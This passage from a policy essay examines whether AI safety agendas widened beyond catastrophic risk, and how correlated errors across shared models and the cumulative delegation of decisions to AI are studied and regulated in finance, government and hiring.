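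Some critics organised separately. AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union's *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19* invited people to an event five weeks after the Pro-Human Assembly. The separate events do not necessarily show hostility between the two groups, since one was about legislation in Washington and the other was for a New York audience. But the official summary of the Sanders-Casar bill does not address the complaint about corporate power that AI Now made at Bletchley.

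*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects the idea that companies warn of extinction to distract people from nearer harms. It points out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. It also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is a good reply to the accusation of bad faith, but it does not settle whether the warnings distract people, because a warning can take up just as much of a minister's time when it is sincere.

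Researchers' priorities may also differ from their estimates of risk. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on over 4,000 researchers' answers to an open question about what worried them most, and concludes that existential threat was not their main concern. Both surveys could be accurate, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still name misinformation as her greatest worry. Together, the surveys are a reason to keep catastrophe on the agenda without letting it determine everything else there.

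### Whether the agenda widened, and why

The agenda widened most where adding issues required little from anyone. Researchers can redefine a term and campaigners can sign a joint declaration without taking anything away from work on rogue models. An institute has to reassign staff to cover a new issue, and the British one took up overreliance while dropping bias. Legislators have to impose burdens on somebody, and the American frontier-model laws still deal almost entirely with catastrophic risks.

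The earlier focus on loss of control probably caused some of the widening in research. Chin and colleagues build openly on the literature about AI takeover, and they would have had less reason to write about loss of control if it had not been publicly prominent. The focus also contributed to the British grants on systemic safety, which came from an institute launched at Bletchley. A research council might have funded similar projects anyway, but having an existing institute with money and a mandate made them easier to fund.

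The case is weaker for labour and civil rights. Unions were already demanding protection from algorithmic management in 2023, and Sanders had campaigned against concentrated wealth for decades before he took up AI. Fear of losing control of AI gave them new allies and some striking quotations, but their demands did not come from it. It may yet help them pass a law, which would matter more than any effect it has had so far.

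New York could provide a clearer test from January 2027. The office that administers the RAISE Act was created out of concern about catastrophic AI. If it proposed that the state's banks and insurers report failures in models they share, it would be using its position to address correlated error as well.

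## Did work on correlated error and delegation go on elsewhere?

Work on both harms continued outside the AI safety summits, but it has gone further on correlated error. Researchers have explained how sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse and measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Financial regulators now watch for the problem, although few of their binding rules address it. Many laws limit the delegation of decisions to AI, but they apply to one decision or one system at a time, so a series of lawful handovers can still leave an institution unable to go back to making its own decisions.

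### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms sharing an algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than their own judgement and nothing goes wrong. The more usual worry is that a flaw in a shared algorithm could affect everyone at once, as one disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop.

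The model has two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a ranking from the only vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but it is the same for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it had its own ranking, it could hire the first name on that ranking, unless the other firm had already hired that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on a ranking is better on average than the second. An independent ranking therefore helps the second firm, and a small gain in accuracy may not make up for losing it.

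A hypothetical example shows why firms might give up their independence anyway. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to any employer. A firm that ranks them itself puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire under a standard model of ranking errors, in which each pair of candidates placed in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm.

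| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 61.8, less than the 62.1 each would get if neither did. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

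In the proof, an algorithm for ranking candidates gradually improves. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better by ranking candidates itself if the algorithm is only as accurate as its own ranking, but does better by adopting the algorithm once it is nearly perfect. At some level of accuracy in between, the two options are equally good. Just above that level, both firms adopt the algorithm, although each would be better off if both still did their own ranking, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.

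The effect can be small. In the example, the total value of the two hires falls by less than 0.5%, and only if the algorithm picks the best candidate between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. With a better algorithm, both firms would gain from sharing. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a different model of a hiring market and concludes that sharing does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But overall welfare can be high even if every firm rejects the same people. The theorem also gives regulators a reason not to rely on competition to restore variety, since a firm makes worse hires if it is the only one to abandon the shared algorithm.

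### How often language models make the same mistake

Buying from different vendors protects a market only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

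Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may be harmless. Kim and colleagues count all wrong answers equally, and more accurate models may tend to choose the one closest to being right. Still, a bank that replaces its supplier with a leading competitor may gain less independence than it expects.

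They also had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because the same quarter of applicants would get every interview. Using a variety of models therefore excluded far fewer applicants than using one model would, but far more than independent rankings would. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

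In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one offer. A shared model had some advantages for applicants. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because those the model ranked highest received several offers and could choose among them. A shared model also reduced the benefit of sending many applications. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. This helps people with little time to apply, but not those whom the shared model underrates.

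Later work has found even more overlap in models' errors in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models answering a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong.

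Researchers have continued to study the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of joint failures across 67 frontier models and another titled "Nine judges, two effective votes". But test questions are only a substitute for real decisions. In 2023 Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text, and found that they all failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. A study of the ten lenders would need their actual decisions about the same applicants. Kim and colleagues point out that New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but that researchers have done little to study errors across firms that share an algorithm.

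### What financial authorities monitor and what they require

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a report on AI in November 2024. It listed four kinds of weakness that AI could make worse: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyberattacks, and poor models, data or governance. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) then examined how well authorities were tracking these weaknesses. It used 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on how firms used AI, but few collected data on AI-related market correlations. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often.

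The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) described correlated error more clearly than any summit text. In it, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misallocate credit, and that some households and businesses could lose access to services. The committee compared this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions mispriced risk together. It also noted that firms can collectively endanger the system even if each manages its own risks well.

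Describing a danger is different from regulating it. The table separates the main British and international measures by their legal force.

| Measure | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FSB reports, 2024 and 2025 | None | Advice on what authorities should monitor |
| Regular survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | None, as it only collects information | Firms' use of AI and of outside suppliers |
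| Model risk principles for banks, 2023 | Supervisors expect banks to follow them | Each bank's management of its own models |
| Senior managers regime | Binding | Executives' responsibility within one firm |
| Critical third parties regime, 2024 | Binding once the Treasury designates a supplier | Failure or disruption of services that many firms need |

Only the last of these gives regulators direct power over a supplier that many firms share. MPs on the Treasury Committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), but confirmed that the Treasury had not yet designated any supplier. She wrote that officials were still gathering evidence.

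Even with designations, the regime is better suited to outages than to correlated errors, which could go unnoticed for years. A lawyer could argue that bad output counts as a failure of the service, but someone would first have to discover the error.

Regulators have since turned to AI agents, which can act on their own. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and others. The partners are simulating a market in which language models manage portfolios. According to the project outline, they want to find out what makes the agents behave alike and whether outsiders can influence that behaviour. In July, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported on a possible emergency measure.

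The Financial Policy Committee warned in November that AI agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This would be an agentless failure, because it could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. The committee thought that the use of agents in important financial functions was still limited.

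The latest edition of the joint survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), also gives some idea of how much firms depend on suppliers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relayed the survey's main figures from the Financial Times. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important, and three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security. About 100 firms completed the full survey, so these figures are approximate.

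In a presentation in Helsinki, Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's secretariat, said that existing frameworks address many of AI's vulnerabilities but that gaps in the data remain. That assessment is reasonable for market stability, since central banks already monitor trading and suppliers, but it is less reassuring about borrowers. If every lender refused the same 50,000 people, the banks might remain sound, and supervisors who looked only for threats to the financial system would have no reason to investigate.

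### Who limits the delegation of decisions?

The most general limit on delegation is in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. The word "solely" left room for organisations to avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that an automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws heavily on it. The AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk uses once its postponed rules apply.

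Financial regulators concentrate on who is responsible for a decision. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA intends to apply its existing rules on senior managers and consumers' interests to AI agents. An executive may therefore be responsible for what an agent does, but this does not limit how many decisions the bank may delegate to agents. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden as saying that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human for every action an agent takes. In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026), the FCA set out its expectations for firms and technology providers.

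Canada has some of the most specific rules for automated decisions in government. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, sorts federal systems into four levels by how seriously they could affect people. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision and the department must have a contingency plan in case the system is unavailable. In the United States, White House guidance from April 2025 requires human oversight of "high-impact" uses by federal agencies, and agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI systems.

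Military rules focus on the use of force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement was not a treaty. Neither limit would have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship, because people still ordered the boarding after delegating the task of working out what the ship carried.

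### Do human reviewers catch errors?

Most of these rules assume that a person who checks an AI system's work will notice when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment that casts doubt on this, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists' training and authority to disagree were not enough to protect them from bad suggestions.

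Reviewers sometimes catch a model's mistakes. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show some incorrect risk scores. They found that call workers were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong. The workers could draw on other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. A reviewer who sees only a model's summary is much less likely to notice a mistake.

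In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies call for, and that the policies can make flawed systems look acceptable. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. Few of the rules above require such evidence.

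Correlated error can weaken one of the main remedies for careless delegation, which is to have a second AI system check the first. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake.

### Many permitted delegations

None of these rules requires anyone to assess an institution's delegations together. Suppose a benefits agency runs six AI systems, and each would take 100 experienced caseworkers to replace in an emergency. All six contingency plans could list the same 100 people and still pass review, because 100 people are enough to replace any one system. But if all six systems depend on one model and the supplier withdraws it, the agency will need 600 caseworkers and have only 100. It will have fewer as those caseworkers retire, unless someone trains replacements.

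A Canadian reviewer would assess each system's effects and plan. An American inventory would list all six systems but would not show whether the agency could still work without them. National audit offices come closest to being able to assess this, because they can examine many departments at once, but they would have to choose to investigate it, and they usually advise governments rather than give them orders.

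Outside government, nobody has even that overview. The FCA's *The Mills Review* recognises that as firms and consumers delegate more, the risks shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. But the FCA regulates only finance, so it cannot add a bank's dependence on AI to that of the hospital, council and power company serving the same town.

Environmental law offers a possible model. EU rules on environmental impact assessment require developers to consider a project's effects together with those of existing and approved projects, because many small projects can together ruin a river even if none would alone. A similar rule could require an agency to count the services it already cannot run by hand before it automates another. Lost expertise is harder to measure than pollution, but an agency can test whether its staff can still do a day's work without the software.

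### Resilience as a remedy

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published in November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They urge governments to reform their institutions.

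Their call for resilience applies to both harms, since a society can prepare for failures without knowing which model will cause them. For correlated error, this could mean making sure that lenders or hospitals don't all depend on one supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that confining powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. For delegation, resilience could mean keeping trained staff and practising work without AI. Institutional reform matters more for delegation, because somebody has to be responsible for the total amount of delegation before anyone can limit it.

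A survey of British finance gives some support to the view that organisations change slowly. According to Business Quarter, 80% of firms that completed the Bank of England and FCA's survey used AI agents to support decisions that humans controlled, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Regulators may therefore have time to act. Cost is a harder objection to building resilience. A bank that keeps a second model and a hospital that keeps extra radiologists both pay every year for protection they may never need. Rivals would undercut them if Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, so resilience probably needs public money or a rule that applies to all competitors.

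### Knowledge, authority or coordination?

Work on correlated error in finance mainly lacks coordination. Researchers know how to measure shared mistakes, and supervisors can already demand information from the firms they regulate. But lenders hold the records of their decisions, suppliers know which firms use their models, and separate officials monitor instability and unfair treatment of customers. A supervisor could ask all ten lenders to run the same test applications and compare the results, which would reveal shared refusals without exchanging real customers' files.

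In hiring, regulators who investigate one employer for discrimination usually also lack the authority to collect decisions from every employer that uses the same software. A mistake shared across those employers may not break any discrimination law if it affects a random mix of applicants.

Researchers have studied individual reviewers much more than the delegation that accumulates across whole institutions, and there is no accepted measure of how long a ministry would need to take back a service from AI. No regulator has a duty to find out, and departments have little reason to compare contingency plans that each look adequate. The best first step is for a government to order these comparisons, which it can do before researchers agree on a perfect measure. An audit office could ask every department which staff would replace each AI system, then check how often the same names appear.
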